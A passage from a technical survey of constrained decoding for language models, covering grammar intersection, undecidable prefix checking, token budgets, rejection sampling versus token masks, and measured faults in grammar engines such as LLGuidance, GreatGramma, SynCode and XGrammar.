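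A finite automaton cannot recognise nested brackets, because the number of open brackets has no limit and a fixed set of states cannot keep count of them. Nested brackets form a context-free language, the kind described by the grammars introduced earlier. An exact filter exists for context-free languages too. The standard construction goes back to Bar-Hillel and colleagues, who showed in 1961 that the intersection of a context-free language and a regular language is also context-free. *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) extends the construction to a wider class of automata.

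To test a prefix s of n characters, one first builds an automaton for all texts that begin with s. It has n + 1 states in a row, numbered from 0 to n. Each character of s leads from one state to the next, and the last state accepts and returns to itself on every character. One then combines the automaton with the grammar. Every symbol A of the grammar becomes a family of symbols [p A q], where [p A q] generates the texts that A generates and that also take the automaton from state p to state q. A rule A → B C, for example, becomes

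[p A q] → [p B r] [r C q] for all states p, r and q

The new grammar generates exactly the valid outputs that begin with s, so s is dead if and only if this grammar generates nothing. A program can check this by marking every symbol that some rule turns directly into characters, then repeatedly marking every symbol that some rule turns into characters and marked symbols, until there are no more to mark. s is live if the start symbol [0 S n] ends up marked, where S is the start symbol of the original grammar.

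For example, the grammar E ::= d | d + E generates sums of the digits 0 and 1, where d is either digit. For the prefix `1+`, the start symbol is [0 E 2]. The digit takes the automaton from state 0 to 1, the plus sign takes it from 1 to 2, and [2 E 2] can generate any further sum. The start symbol is therefore marked, and the prefix is live. For `1++`, the start symbol is [0 E 3], and after the first digit and plus sign, the rest must come from [2 E 3]. Every sum begins with a digit, but only a plus sign leads out of state 2, so [2 E 3] generates nothing and the prefix is dead.

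The new grammar can be much larger than the original. *Regular realizability problems and context-free languages* (2015) gives the number of its symbols as |N| × |Q|² + 1, where |N| is the number of symbols that have rules in the original grammar and |Q| is the number of states. With 100 such symbols and a prefix of 100 characters, which needs 101 states, the new grammar has about a million symbols, and each original rule of the form A → B C produces about a million rules (101³). Many of these symbols and rules are useless because, as *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) notes, the textbook construction includes pairs of states that no path connects. Almost half of all pairs are unconnected in the automaton for a prefix, because it never moves backwards.

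*Circuit Evaluation for Finite Semirings* (2016) confirms that building the grammar and testing whether it generates anything both take polynomial time. Repeating them from scratch for every possible next token would still be far too slow, so practical checkers instead update a parser as the text grows.

The construction fails if an output must satisfy two context-free grammars at once. The intersection of two context-free languages is not always context-free, and no program can decide for every pair of grammars whether any text satisfies both. Checking a finished text against both grammars is still easy.

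### An oracle with no exact filter

A single oracle can make the problem undecidable. The proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computer programs. Its oracle accepts a text exactly when the text consists of a description M of a Turing machine, followed by `#` and n ones, and the machine halts within n steps when started on an empty tape. The description M contains no `#`.

1. The oracle is decidable. It checks the format, runs the machine for n steps and sees whether it has halted.
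2. If the machine halts after k steps, the model can complete the prefix M`#` by adding k ones, so the prefix is live.
3. If the machine never halts, no number of ones is enough, and any other character breaks the format. The prefix is dead.
4. An exact filter would trigger on M`#` exactly when the machine never halts. One could then use the filter to decide for every machine whether it halts.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no program is an exact filter for this oracle.

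Each property is still trivial to obtain alone, by never triggering or by always triggering, but no filter has both.

Allowing late detection does not make the problem decidable either. Suppose a sound filter eventually triggered on every hopeless text, perhaps only after many ones. We could run the machine M while applying the filter to M`#`, M`#1`, M`#11` and so on. Either M would halt or the filter would trigger, so we would learn whether M halts.

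Useful sound filters are still possible. A filter can reject any text with a character other than 1 after the `#`, and any machine whose description has no halting instruction. But there is no best sound filter, because every sound filter misses at least one dead prefix, and also rejecting that prefix gives a better filter that is still sound.

To confirm that a prefix is live, a program can try all suffixes in order of length and run the oracle on each. If the prefix is live, the search eventually succeeds, but if it is dead, the search never ends. A practical checker therefore has to give up at some point. If it then lets the prefix pass, it is a sound filter that misses some dead prefixes. If it rejects the prefix, it is a complete filter that rejects some live ones, as with the type search of Mündler and colleagues. Aceto and colleagues mention an argument for a related limit in runtime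 monitoring, that a safety property can be monitored only if it is recursively enumerable, which means roughly that a program can eventually confirm every violation.

The halting oracle is artificial, but ordinary type checking can lead to the same result. Nagy and colleagues note that whether a prefix can still become valid is undecidable in general, even for constraints that are decidable on finished programs. For generating well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript, they cite a proof that no checker is both sound and complete. They chose a checker that never rejects a live prefix.

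One reason Kim and colleagues give for relaxing soundness is that enforcing it precisely for an arbitrary oracle is often undecidable. Since a sound filter always exists, the difficulty must lie in checking whether a given filter is sound. For the halting oracle, a filter that rejects only the text M`#` is sound exactly when the machine M never halts, so no program can check the soundness of every filter.

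### Token budgets

Users limit the number of tokens a model can write, so a prefix that could become valid in principle may not have enough tokens left to do so. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that most grammar-based decoders do not account for this limit. They keep every prefix extendable, but the output is still invalid if the limit cuts it off before it is complete.

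Let d(s) be the smallest number of further tokens that can make the prefix s valid, and let it be infinite if none can. If K tokens remain, the prefix is dead under the budget exactly when

d(s) > K

A token budget acts as a stricter oracle, so sound filters stay sound, but complete ones can start to miss dead prefixes. Even a task that had no dead prefixes can now have them. The summary that must mention "time off" is dead once too few tokens remain for those words, and a text with ten open brackets is dead once the remaining tokens cannot close them. Whether a prefix is dead now also depends on how the model tokenizes it, because a model that writes 12 as two tokens has one fewer left than a model that writes it as one.

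A filter that can only estimate d(s) may still be sound or complete, depending on the direction of the error. Suppose it rejects a prefix whenever the estimate exceeds K. If the estimate is never too high, every rejection is justified, so the filter is sound. If the estimate is never too low, every prefix that passes can be finished within the limit K, so the filter is complete.

Collura and colleagues estimate how many more tokens an output needs to become valid, and their estimates are never too low. Before decoding starts, their program finds the smallest number of tokens needed for each basic unit of the grammar, such as a keyword or a bracket. It then adds these numbers up along the route to a valid ending that gives the smallest total. During decoding, it discards any continuation whose estimate exceeds the remaining token budget. They prove that the decoder always returns a valid output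 if the initial estimate is within the budget.

To keep this guarantee, the method wrongly rejects some prefixes. Adding up separate units can overstate the distance, because a single token may contain two closing brackets. After `((1`, the units add up to two tokens, but the single token `))` would be enough. With one token left, the method therefore discards this prefix even though it is live. It also limits the stack height, so it discards very deeply nested texts.

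The distance is harder to compute for other languages. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) deals with a notation for sentence meaning that is not context-free, where the distance from a prefix to a complete output depends on the prefix's full structural state.

In theory, a token budget removes the undecidability. With K tokens left and a finite vocabulary, a program can run the oracle on each of the finitely many continuations. For the halting oracle, it is enough to run the machine for as many steps as there are 1s that still fit in the budget. But for an arbitrary oracle, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a remaining budget of ten allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations, so a practical filter has to rely on the structure of the language or accept some mistakes.

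## Why rejecting a good prefix costs more than missing a bad one

With early rejection, a missed dead prefix wastes tokens, while a wrong rejection removes valid outputs from the results for good. Kim and colleagues therefore want each of their filters to be sound, but do not require any of them to be complete. The difference between the two errors follows from the loop that early rejection runs:

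1. Start with an empty text.
2. Sample the next token from the model and append it.
3. If the token is not the end marker, run the filter on the text. If the filter triggers, discard the text and go back to step 1. Otherwise go back to step 2.
4. If the token is the end marker, run the oracle. If the oracle accepts the output, return it. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

### Why a sound filter leaves the distribution unchanged

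Each start from an empty text is an attempt. As before, P(w) is the probability that the model gives to a finished output w, and V is the total probability of all valid outputs. K is the set of valid outputs that have no prefix on which the filter triggers, and P(K) is their total probability.

1. The loop samples from the model without altering its probabilities. One attempt therefore returns w with probability P(w) if w is in K, and with probability 0 otherwise.
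2. One attempt returns some output with probability P(K).
3. Attempts are independent of each other. The probability that j attempts fail and the next one returns w is (1 − P(K))ʲ × P(w). Adding this up over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives P(w)/P(K).
4. A sound filter never triggers on a prefix of a valid output, so K contains every valid output and P(K) = V. The loop therefore returns w with probability P(w)/V, exactly as plain rejection sampling does.

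Misses do not appear in this calculation. If the filter misses a dead prefix, the oracle rejects the finished output in step 4, and the loop starts again. A sound filter therefore gives the same distribution whether it catches every dead prefix or none.

If the filter is unsound, some valid outputs may lie outside K. Each attempt returns them with probability 0, so retrying never produces them. The remaining outputs become more frequent by a factor of V/P(K). A single wrong rejection can remove many outputs. In the odd sums, a filter that rejects `1+2` blocks `1+21`, `1+221` and every other valid sum that begins this way. If a filter rejects some beginning of every valid output, the loop never ends.

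The harm from rejecting a good prefix depends on how often the model would have written the lost outputs. If their combined probability is one in a million, hardly anyone will notice, which is the reasoning behind distributional soundness. But outputs that share a beginning often share an approach to the task, so the lost outputs can be mostly one kind of solution. Later sections report experiments that measure this harm.

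### What each error costs in tokens

The average number of tokens per valid output is the average attempt length divided by the share of attempts that succeed. In this example, every output has ten tokens, half of all outputs are invalid, and the fault always appears at token two. The table compares four ways of running the loop.

| Filter | Tokens per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Tokens per valid output | Share of valid outputs that can appear |
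|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 50% | 20 | all |
| sound, catches half the faults | 8 | 50% | 16 | all |
| exact | 6 | 50% | 12 | all |
| catches every fault, but also rejects 40% of valid outputs at token two | 4.4 | 30% | about 14.7 | 60% |

With the sound filter that catches half the faults, half of the attempts are valid and run to ten tokens. The filter stops a quarter at token two, and the other quarter run to ten tokens before the oracle rejects them. The average attempt takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 8 tokens, and dividing by the success rate of one half gives 16 tokens per valid output.

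With the unsound filter, only 30 per cent of attempts reach the end, and the other 70 per cent stop at token two. An attempt therefore takes 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 tokens on average, and each valid output takes 4.4/0.3, or about 14.7. The unsound filter uses fewer tokens than the sound one that misses half the faults, and everything it returns is valid. Someone who checked only the token count and the validity rate would not notice that the filter had removed 40 per cent of the valid outputs, weighted by probability. In this example, a filter that catches every fault would have to reject half of the valid outputs before it needed 16 tokens per valid output, and two thirds before it needed as many as using no filter.

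The number of tokens wasted by missing a fault depends on where the fault appears. If it appears at token nine instead of token two, an exact filter reduces the tokens generated from 20 to only 19, so missing half the faults adds half a token on average.

Misses waste many more tokens when valid outputs are rare. If only one output in a hundred is valid and the fault is at token two, getting a valid output takes an average of 1,000 tokens without a filter, 604 with a sound filter that catches half the faults, and 208 with an exact one. The distribution is the same in all three cases, but a user with a fixed budget may run out of tokens before getting a valid output. For that user, an unsound filter that returns some valid outputs can be more useful than a sound one that returns none.

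### Why token masks distort the probabilities

Constrained decoding avoids these restarts by removing forbidden tokens at each step, but it changes the distribution of outputs even if the checker is exact. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the checker rejects only `01`.

| Output | Probability under the model | With restarts | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
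| `00` | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `01` | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| `10` | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `11` | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Both first tokens are live, so the mask allows both and the model picks each half the time. After a 0, the mask allows only another 0, so `00` receives all the probability that the model had divided between `00` and `01`. With restarts, a model that draws `01` starts again from the first token, where it may choose 1 instead.

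In general, let Zᵢ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step i. Masking divides the probabilities of these tokens by Zᵢ, so the whole output w has probability

P(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

instead of P(w)/V. The product differs from one output to another. It is 1/2 for `00` and 1 for `10` and `11`. Masks therefore favour outputs that pass through points where the model would probably have made a mistake.

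Resampling only the rejected token does not help. Biagiola and colleagues describe a form of constrained decoding that samples a token, checks it, and resamples it if the check fails. This gives the same distribution as a mask, because the earlier tokens stay in the text.

The distortion can be much larger in longer outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits at random and the grammar accepts only `00000` and strings that begin with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but with a mask, `00000` has probability 1/2.

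A mask can also force a model to write unnatural code. In the Rust example from the previous section, an exact checker forbids the dot after `let prio = tag`, so the model has to extend `tag` into a longer name that it has not yet defined. As Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues point out, the sensible repair is to go back two lines and make `tag` a copy of the data. A mask cannot change that earlier line, but the model could write it differently after a restart.

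Parys and colleagues measured how the distortion affects the quality of valid outputs. In one test, Llama3.1-8B wrote SQL queries for questions from the Spider collection. With a grammar mask, 52.5 per cent of the queries returned the right result, compared with 57.8 per cent with an exact sampling method that enforced the same grammar. They also used models to write starting files for fuzzing, which tests software with many slightly altered inputs. For an XML parser, tests that started from the exact method's files executed about 7,985 lines of the parser's code, compared with about 7,115 for the masked model's files.

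### Constrained adaptive rejection sampling

The exact method in these experiments is constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues developed. Plain rejection sampling can repeat the same mistake. CARS stores dead prefixes in a tree, with one branch for each token, and changes the model's probabilities so later attempts avoid them.

For each prefix u, let pᵤ be the probability that the model avoids every stored dead prefix when it continues from u. It is 0 if u is a stored dead prefix or extends one, and 1 if no continuation of u can reach one. For the prefixes in between, CARS works backwards from the end of the tree. Write ua for the prefix u followed by the token a:

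pᵤ = sum over all tokens a of P(a | u) × pᵤₐ

It then samples the next token from new probabilities R:

R(a | u) = P(a | u) × pᵤₐ / pᵤ

In the two-token example, every pᵤ is 1 at first. If the first attempt produces `01`, the oracle rejects it and CARS sets its value to 0. The value for `0` then falls to 1/2, and the value for the empty text falls to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. On the next attempt, the first token is 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. After a 0, the second token is always 0. Each of the three valid outputs now has probability 1/3, which is correct, and no further attempt can fail.

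This works because the correction factors cancel. Multiplying R along a whole output w gives P(w)/p₀, where p₀ is the value for the empty text. Every output that avoids the stored prefixes therefore has its probability multiplied by 1/p₀, so valid outputs keep their relative probabilities. An attempt succeeds with probability V/p₀, which rises as new dead prefixes reduce p₀.

The argument holds only if every stored prefix is dead. If a filter wrongly rejects a live prefix and CARS stores it, the valid outputs that begin with it get probability 0, just as they do in the simple loop. Leaving a dead prefix out of the tree only makes later attempts less efficient. Parys and colleagues point out that CARS can skip the check wherever it would take too long, and the distribution stays exact.

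If the model writes `0++` in the small grammar for sums, older adaptive rejection sampling stores only that prefix. CARS also stores the forbidden alternatives at each earlier step, such as `+` at the start or `01`. In Parys and colleagues' example, storing `0++` alone removes about 9 per cent of the model's total probability, while storing all the alternatives as well removes about 64 per cent. CARS can store forbidden alternatives even when the output is valid.

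It needs a checker that can quickly test every possible next token. Kim and colleagues use a simpler version with their filters. When a filter triggers, they store the current prefix and start again.

To get 100 valid molecules from Llama3.1-8B, plain rejection sampling needed 793 attempts on average, adaptive rejection sampling 220 and CARS 183. For the XML files, CARS produced 100 valid outputs in 440 attempts, while the other two methods did not reach 100 within 2,000. The tree used 431 megabytes in the median run and 285 gigabytes in the largest.

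CARS works poorly when invalid outputs have little in common. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, the model may generate different tokens before that position each time, so each stored prefix rules out very little. On one SQL fuzzing task, CARS failed to produce 100 valid outputs in 2,000 attempts with any of the models tested.

### Approximate corrections for masks

Other methods keep the mask and try to correct its probabilities. Özgü and colleagues derive the ideal correction, which is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model will produce a valid output after choosing it, and then rescale. In the two-token example, this chance is 1/2 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, which gives the correct probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Computing this chance exactly for a real model would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations,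 so practical methods estimate it.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns the estimate in advance. They draw 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model for each grammar and record whether each one parses. A small statistical model then learns to predict success from the candidate token and the current state of the lexer and parser. They measured the distance from the correct distribution with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, SHIM's divergence was on average four to five times lower than that of masks alone, at about the same speed. But on one of four SQL queries, masks alone came closer. In a small speed test, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output, so choosing between them partly means trading speed against exactness.

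Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends several unfinished outputs in parallel. At each step it multiplies each output's weight by Zᵢ, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allowed. It then tends to drop outputs with low weights and copy those with high ones. In the two-token example, an output that begins with 0 loses half its weight at the second step, which cancels the advantage that the mask gave it. The distribution approaches the correct one as the number of parallel outputs grows.

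Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, show why a low Zᵢ is a useful warning. If no word may exceed five characters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it then has almost no plausible way to continue. Computing Zᵢ normally requires checking the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Their method estimates it by sampling tokens until two have passed the check, without drawing any rejected token again. If it rejects n tokens in total, and those rejected before the first success have combined probability ψ, the estimate is

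(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

After a first 0 in the two-token example, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1/4 half of the time. These average to 1/2, the true value of Z₂. Single estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires them to be right on average.

In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) add a forecast from a hidden Markov model, a simpler model of text that they train to imitate the language model and for which they can compute the chance of a valid ending. With 16 parallel outputs, this raised the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B's function calls in JSON from 69.7 to 71.6 per cent. Generation with the most accurate version was about ten times slower than without constraints.

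*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises an output so that its distribution approaches the correct one. Parys and colleagues object that early results can be badly biased and that there is no clear rule for when to stop.

### When a miss is the worse error

The case for preferring soundness depends on the oracle testing every finished output and on a failed attempt doing no harm beyond the tokens it uses. Without the final test, a missed fault can lead to an invalid result. In the ten-token example, the sound filter that catches half the faults would let through one invalid output for every two valid ones. The filter that rejects 40 per cent of the valid outputs would still return only valid ones, so it would be better for someone who needs reliable output more than variety.

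Kim and colleagues' sampling loop has no final test and returns any text that reaches the end marker without a trigger. Such a test is sometimes unavailable, for example when checking for leaks in new conversations. Even an exact filter cannot replace it, because the model may stop before the text becomes valid.

Nagy and colleagues keep the final test in *ChopChop*. They prove that if this test is correct, everything the system returns is valid, even when its prefix checker lets dead prefixes pass. The system also keeps a list of unfinished texts, so when one fails, it can continue from another.

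Completeness matters much more for a mask that cannot backtrack. If the mask allows a dead prefix, generation either reaches a point where no token is allowed or ends with an invalid output. After a wrong rejection, the model has to choose another token, but it can often still produce a valid output. Wrong rejections do remove some valid outputs, but even a sound mask distorts the output distribution.

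A token limit can cause such misses even if the checker is exact for the grammar. Dang and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B 128 tokens for each function call in JSON. With ordinary masks, almost 5 per cent of the outputs broke the required format. When the masks also accounted for the remaining tokens, no outputs broke it.

Restarting also cannot undo the damage if somebody has already read the text. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that check a chatbot's answer for harmful content while the user watches it appear. Holding the answer back until the check is complete would avoid the problem but make the user wait. Showing it immediately creates what they call an exposure window, in which the user may see harmful text before the classifier has judged it.

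Their classifier, StreamGuard, therefore estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. To train it, they generated several continuations of each unfinished answer, had another model score them for harm, and averaged the scores. The text "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it should get a high score if most continuations are harmful. A filter that stops the answer there is unsound by design, because the answer could still have ended harmlessly.

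Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If showing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in ten, although many of the stopped answers would have been fine. In a test on 813 harmful answers, the largest version of StreamGuard missed 4.9 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for a classifier of similar size that detects when an answer has already become harmful. StreamGuard triggered by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6 per cent of cases, so users could still have seen part of that sentence. It raised false alarms on 4.5 per cent of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, about the same rate as the other classifier.

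The same reasoning applies when software acts on an output before it is complete. If a program runs each SQL statement as soon as the model finishes it, discarding the rest of the text does not restore a table that an earlier statement deleted.

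## Checking every next token against a grammar

Bhat and colleagues describe three stages in which a grammar checker works out the mask for the next token. The checker turns the model's tokens into characters, a lexer groups the characters into terminals, and a parser reads the terminals in order and fails if they break the grammar's rules. A terminal is a kind of text that the grammar treats as a single symbol. For example, `7` and `12` are both instances of N, the terminal for numbers.

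### From tokens to a mask

Bhat and colleagues use this grammar for the sums with parentheses mentioned earlier:

E ::= A | A + E

A ::= N | ( E )

A sum E is one or more items joined by plus signs, and an item A is a number or a sum in parentheses. The model's vocabulary has nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`.

Suppose the model has written `1`. The lexer cannot pass a number to the parser yet, because the next token may add another digit. It keeps the `1` as an unfinished terminal, and the parser has received nothing. The checker then considers where each token would lead:

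- `2` makes the number 12, which is still unfinished. Every continuation starts with N, and N alone is a valid sum, so the mask allows `2`.
- `+` ends the number. The lexer passes N to the parser and starts on the plus sign. Every continuation now starts with N +, and N + N is a valid sum, so the mask allows `+`.
- `)` also ends the number, and every continuation starts with N ). The parser's stack holds no open parenthesis for it to close, so the mask blocks `)`.
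- `(` would put an opening parenthesis directly after a number. No sum contains that, so the mask blocks `(`.

After `(1`, the lexer is in the same state as after `1`, but the parser has an open parenthesis on its stack. The parser can now read `N )`, so the mask allows `)`. The table gives the full masks for these two texts and for `1+`.

| Text so far | The mask allows | The mask blocks | End marker |
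|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `1+`, space | `(`, `)`, `)+` | allows |
| `(1` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `)`, `1+`, `)+`, space | `(` | blocks |
| `1+` | `1`, `2`, `12`, `(`, `1+`, space | `+`, `)`, `)+` | blocks |

The end marker follows a stricter rule than the other tokens. Bhat and colleagues say that a parser allows a sequence of terminals if it has not failed on it, and accepts the sequence if it has also reached a state where the text may stop. The parser accepts N. It allows N + but does not accept it, because a value has to follow the plus sign, and it does not allow + N. An ordinary token only has to keep the text allowed, but the parser must accept the text before the end marker can be added. If the model tries to stop after `1`, the lexer first passes the unfinished number to the parser, which then accepts the sequence.

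A text that the parser allows is guaranteed to be a live prefix only if the parser has no dead ends. For example, suppose an extra rule lets a sum begin with `[` followed by a symbol X, and the only rule for X is X ::= 1 X. The parser can read `[111` without failing, but no text can complete X. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that a parser ready for more input can always reach a complete text. If a grammar breaks this assumption, the checker misses dead prefixes. The marking procedure for empty grammars, described earlier, can find symbols like X, so a tool can remove them before generation starts.

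### Where tokens and terminals disagree

The boundaries of tokens and terminals rarely coincide. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, show how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models divides this line of JSON:

`{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`

The line has twelve tokens but only nine terminals: two braces, three strings, two colons, a comma and a number. The token `","` closes one string, adds the comma and opens the next string. The text THE ULTIMATE takes four tokens, and its quotation marks are in two other tokens. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) reports that researchers have identified this mismatch between tokens and terminals as a primary source of correctness failures in constrained decoding.

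Lexers add another difficulty because most follow the longest-match rule, also known as maximal munch, which reads `++` as one increment operator rather than two plus signs. Such a lexer cannot finish a terminal until it reads a character that does not fit, so at any moment the model's text may end in a terminal that the lexer has not yet passed to the parser.

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, use a small language to show why the checker must account for this unfinished piece. The terminal B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B and ending with C. After `aba`, the lexer has passed one B to the parser and kept the last `a`, which could begin either terminal. If the model now adds `b`, the parser still has only the first B, so it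 reports no error. But `abab` can no longer become valid, because the second terminal can now only be a B and the grammar requires a C there.

A checker that passed only finished terminals to the parser would allow that `b`, and masking cannot undo a token once the model has chosen it. Every token except another `b` would then make the parser fail, so the model could write only `b`s until it reached its token limit. To prevent this, the checker also has to work out which terminals the unfinished piece can still become.

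### What engines compute in advance

A filter for early rejection checks only the token the model has chosen, but building a mask requires checking every token in the vocabulary. According to Li and colleagues, the vocabulary has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Moskal and colleagues put the time available for a mask at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model and on how many texts the server generates at once. If the mask takes no longer than that, the processor can prepare it while the graphics chip runs the model, and the constraint adds almost no delay.

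Testing tokens one by one takes far longer. Park and colleagues timed Outlines, an engine that tests tokens this way for context-free grammars, on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. Outlines took about 3 seconds per token with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and between 13 and 15 seconds with vocabularies above 128,000.

A program can avoid testing every token separately by arranging the vocabulary as a tree, in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with twelve tokens and a rule that allows only digits. Five of the tokens begin with `a`, so a single failed test on that letter rules out all five. The program also skips `1e1` and `1e2` once `1e` has failed, and needs six tests in all. Skipping these tokens is safe because if a prefix can no longer become valid, neither can any extension of it.

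Their engine, LLGuidance, also avoids running the parser where it can. Many tokens stay within one terminal, so the lexer alone can check them, and the parser runs in only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the tests. Inside a JSON string, almost any token may come next, which would make the tree slow to search, so for such places the engine stores precomputed masks for large groups of ordinary text tokens. LLGuidance takes about 50 microseconds per mask on a benchmark of JSON formats.

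GreatGramma, the algorithm of Park and colleagues, does more of the work in a preparation phase that runs once for each grammar and vocabulary. For every lexer state and every token, it records the terminals that the token would complete, followed by one terminal that could come next. Bhat and colleagues call this sequence a head. After an unfinished number, the token `+` has the head N +, and `)` has the head N ). The tokens `1`, `2` and `12` all have the head N, so one test covers all three. The algorithm then looks up the heads that pass in a reversed copy of the table to find their tokens.

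The preparation phase also sorts the heads for each state of the parser:

- Some heads are always possible. If the parser can read a head with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, because it never has to look below the entries it added itself. At the start of a sum, N + belongs here.
- Some are never possible. If a head fails even in a version of the parser that ignores the stack, it fails in the real parser too. N N belongs here, since a value cannot directly follow a value.
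- The rest depend on the stack, as N ) does. Only these need a test while the model is writing.

In the tests by Park and colleagues, GreatGramma took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token after 25 to 261 seconds of preparation. SynCode, an earlier engine that also prepares tables, took 47 to 71 milliseconds after 9 to 54 minutes. With the larger vocabularies, GreatGramma still exceeded the 10-millisecond limit.

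Li and colleagues remove the remaining tests with parser stack classification. They prove that, for any token, a finite automaton can determine from the parser's stack whether the token is valid. They then merge the automata for all tokens into one, which computes the whole mask in a single pass over the stack. This method computes masks for programming languages up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, but preparation can take a long time for a complex grammar.

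Long preparation is a particular problem for software agents, because each request can offer dozens or hundreds of tools with their own output formats. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reuses stored masks for the parts that different grammars share, and computes others only when they are needed during generation.

### What the GreatGramma proof covers

All these shortcuts replace the question of whether a valid continuation exists with a search in tables, and a mistake in the tables can go unnoticed. Bhat and colleagues therefore proved GreatGramma correct in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. Their theorem concerns a live prefix w and a candidate token v:

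the checker allows v after w ⇔ some sequence of tokens u makes wvu a text of the grammar

the checker allows the end marker after w ⇔ w is already a text of the grammar

A filter that triggers when the model picks a token outside the mask is therefore exact for the grammar. The mask depends only on the characters written so far, so it is the same whether the model wrote 12 as one token or two.

The theorem holds under these assumptions:

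- Every single character is also a token.
- No terminal is empty.
- The lexer and the parser have no dead ends.
- The language has a universal separator. This is a whitespace character that ends any terminal before it, occurs inside no other terminal and has no effect on the parser.

The algorithm needs to look only one terminal ahead because of the separator. Suppose the parser expects two numbers in a row. The lexer cannot produce them from digits alone, because it reads `1` and `2` together as 12. With a separator between the digits, it reads two numbers, and the parser ignores the separator. The lexer can therefore produce terminals in any order the parser needs, and the checker need not test whether the characters allow that order.

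This reasoning fails without a separator. If a grammar required exactly two numbers in a row and allowed nothing between them, no text could be valid. The checker would still allow `1`, because the parser accepts a number as the first token. This is a miss, and Bhat and colleagues rely on the separator in the half of the proof that deals with misses.

For a small version of JSON, Park and colleagues proved that the newline meets the condition. A space would not, because it can occur inside a string. Python and YAML, a format for configuration files, may have no suitable character, since both use line breaks and indentation to express structure. The theorem may therefore not apply to the Python grammar in the speed tests. It also covers the checker written in Lean, not the 900 lines of Python that they timed. Finally, it takes the lexer and parser as given, so it does not rule out errors in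 translating a grammar into them.

While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published algorithm. It appears with a terminal defined by the expression `(ab)*a`, which matches `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. The lexer's automaton for this terminal has two states. An `a` takes it from the start state to an accepting state, and a `b` takes it back. The published construction allowed the end marker in the start state so that the model could stop before writing anything. But the automaton is also in the start state after `ab`, so the lexer accepted the end marker there even though the terminal was unfinished.

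The text `ab` is a live prefix because another `a` completes it, so it was correct to allow it. The error was allowing the model to stop there, because a system that relies only on the mask would return the invalid output. The corrected lexer has a separate start state that it never re-enters.

### Faults in working engines

Other engines have had worse faults. Park and colleagues found that SynCode blocked valid tokens in their Go programs with all three vocabularies they tried. XGrammar, the predecessor of XGrammar-2, failed to compile the Java grammar and either crashed or looped endlessly on the other two grammars. Park and colleagues call the blocking of valid tokens a soundness bug, which is also the right term when describing a filter, although it would be a failure of completeness in the later Lean paper's terminology.

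They suspect that SynCode blocked these tokens because it looks ahead only a fixed number of terminals. Li and colleagues, who developed parser stack classification, report that the same design can also cause the opposite error. SynCode checks only the first two terminals of each token, so it can allow a token whose later terminals break the grammar.

The most extensive measurements concern JSON Schema, a notation for specifying the JSON a program expects, such as which fields an object must have or how long a list may be. The oracle here is a validator that checks a finished text against one schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, early 2025) tested four open-source engines on the official test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid texts and covers 45 features of the notation. The paper calls an engine over-constrained if it rejects a valid text and under-constrained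 if it admits an invalid one. The table gives the number of features for which each error occurred at least once.

| Engine | Failed to compile a schema | Rejected valid text | Admitted invalid text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

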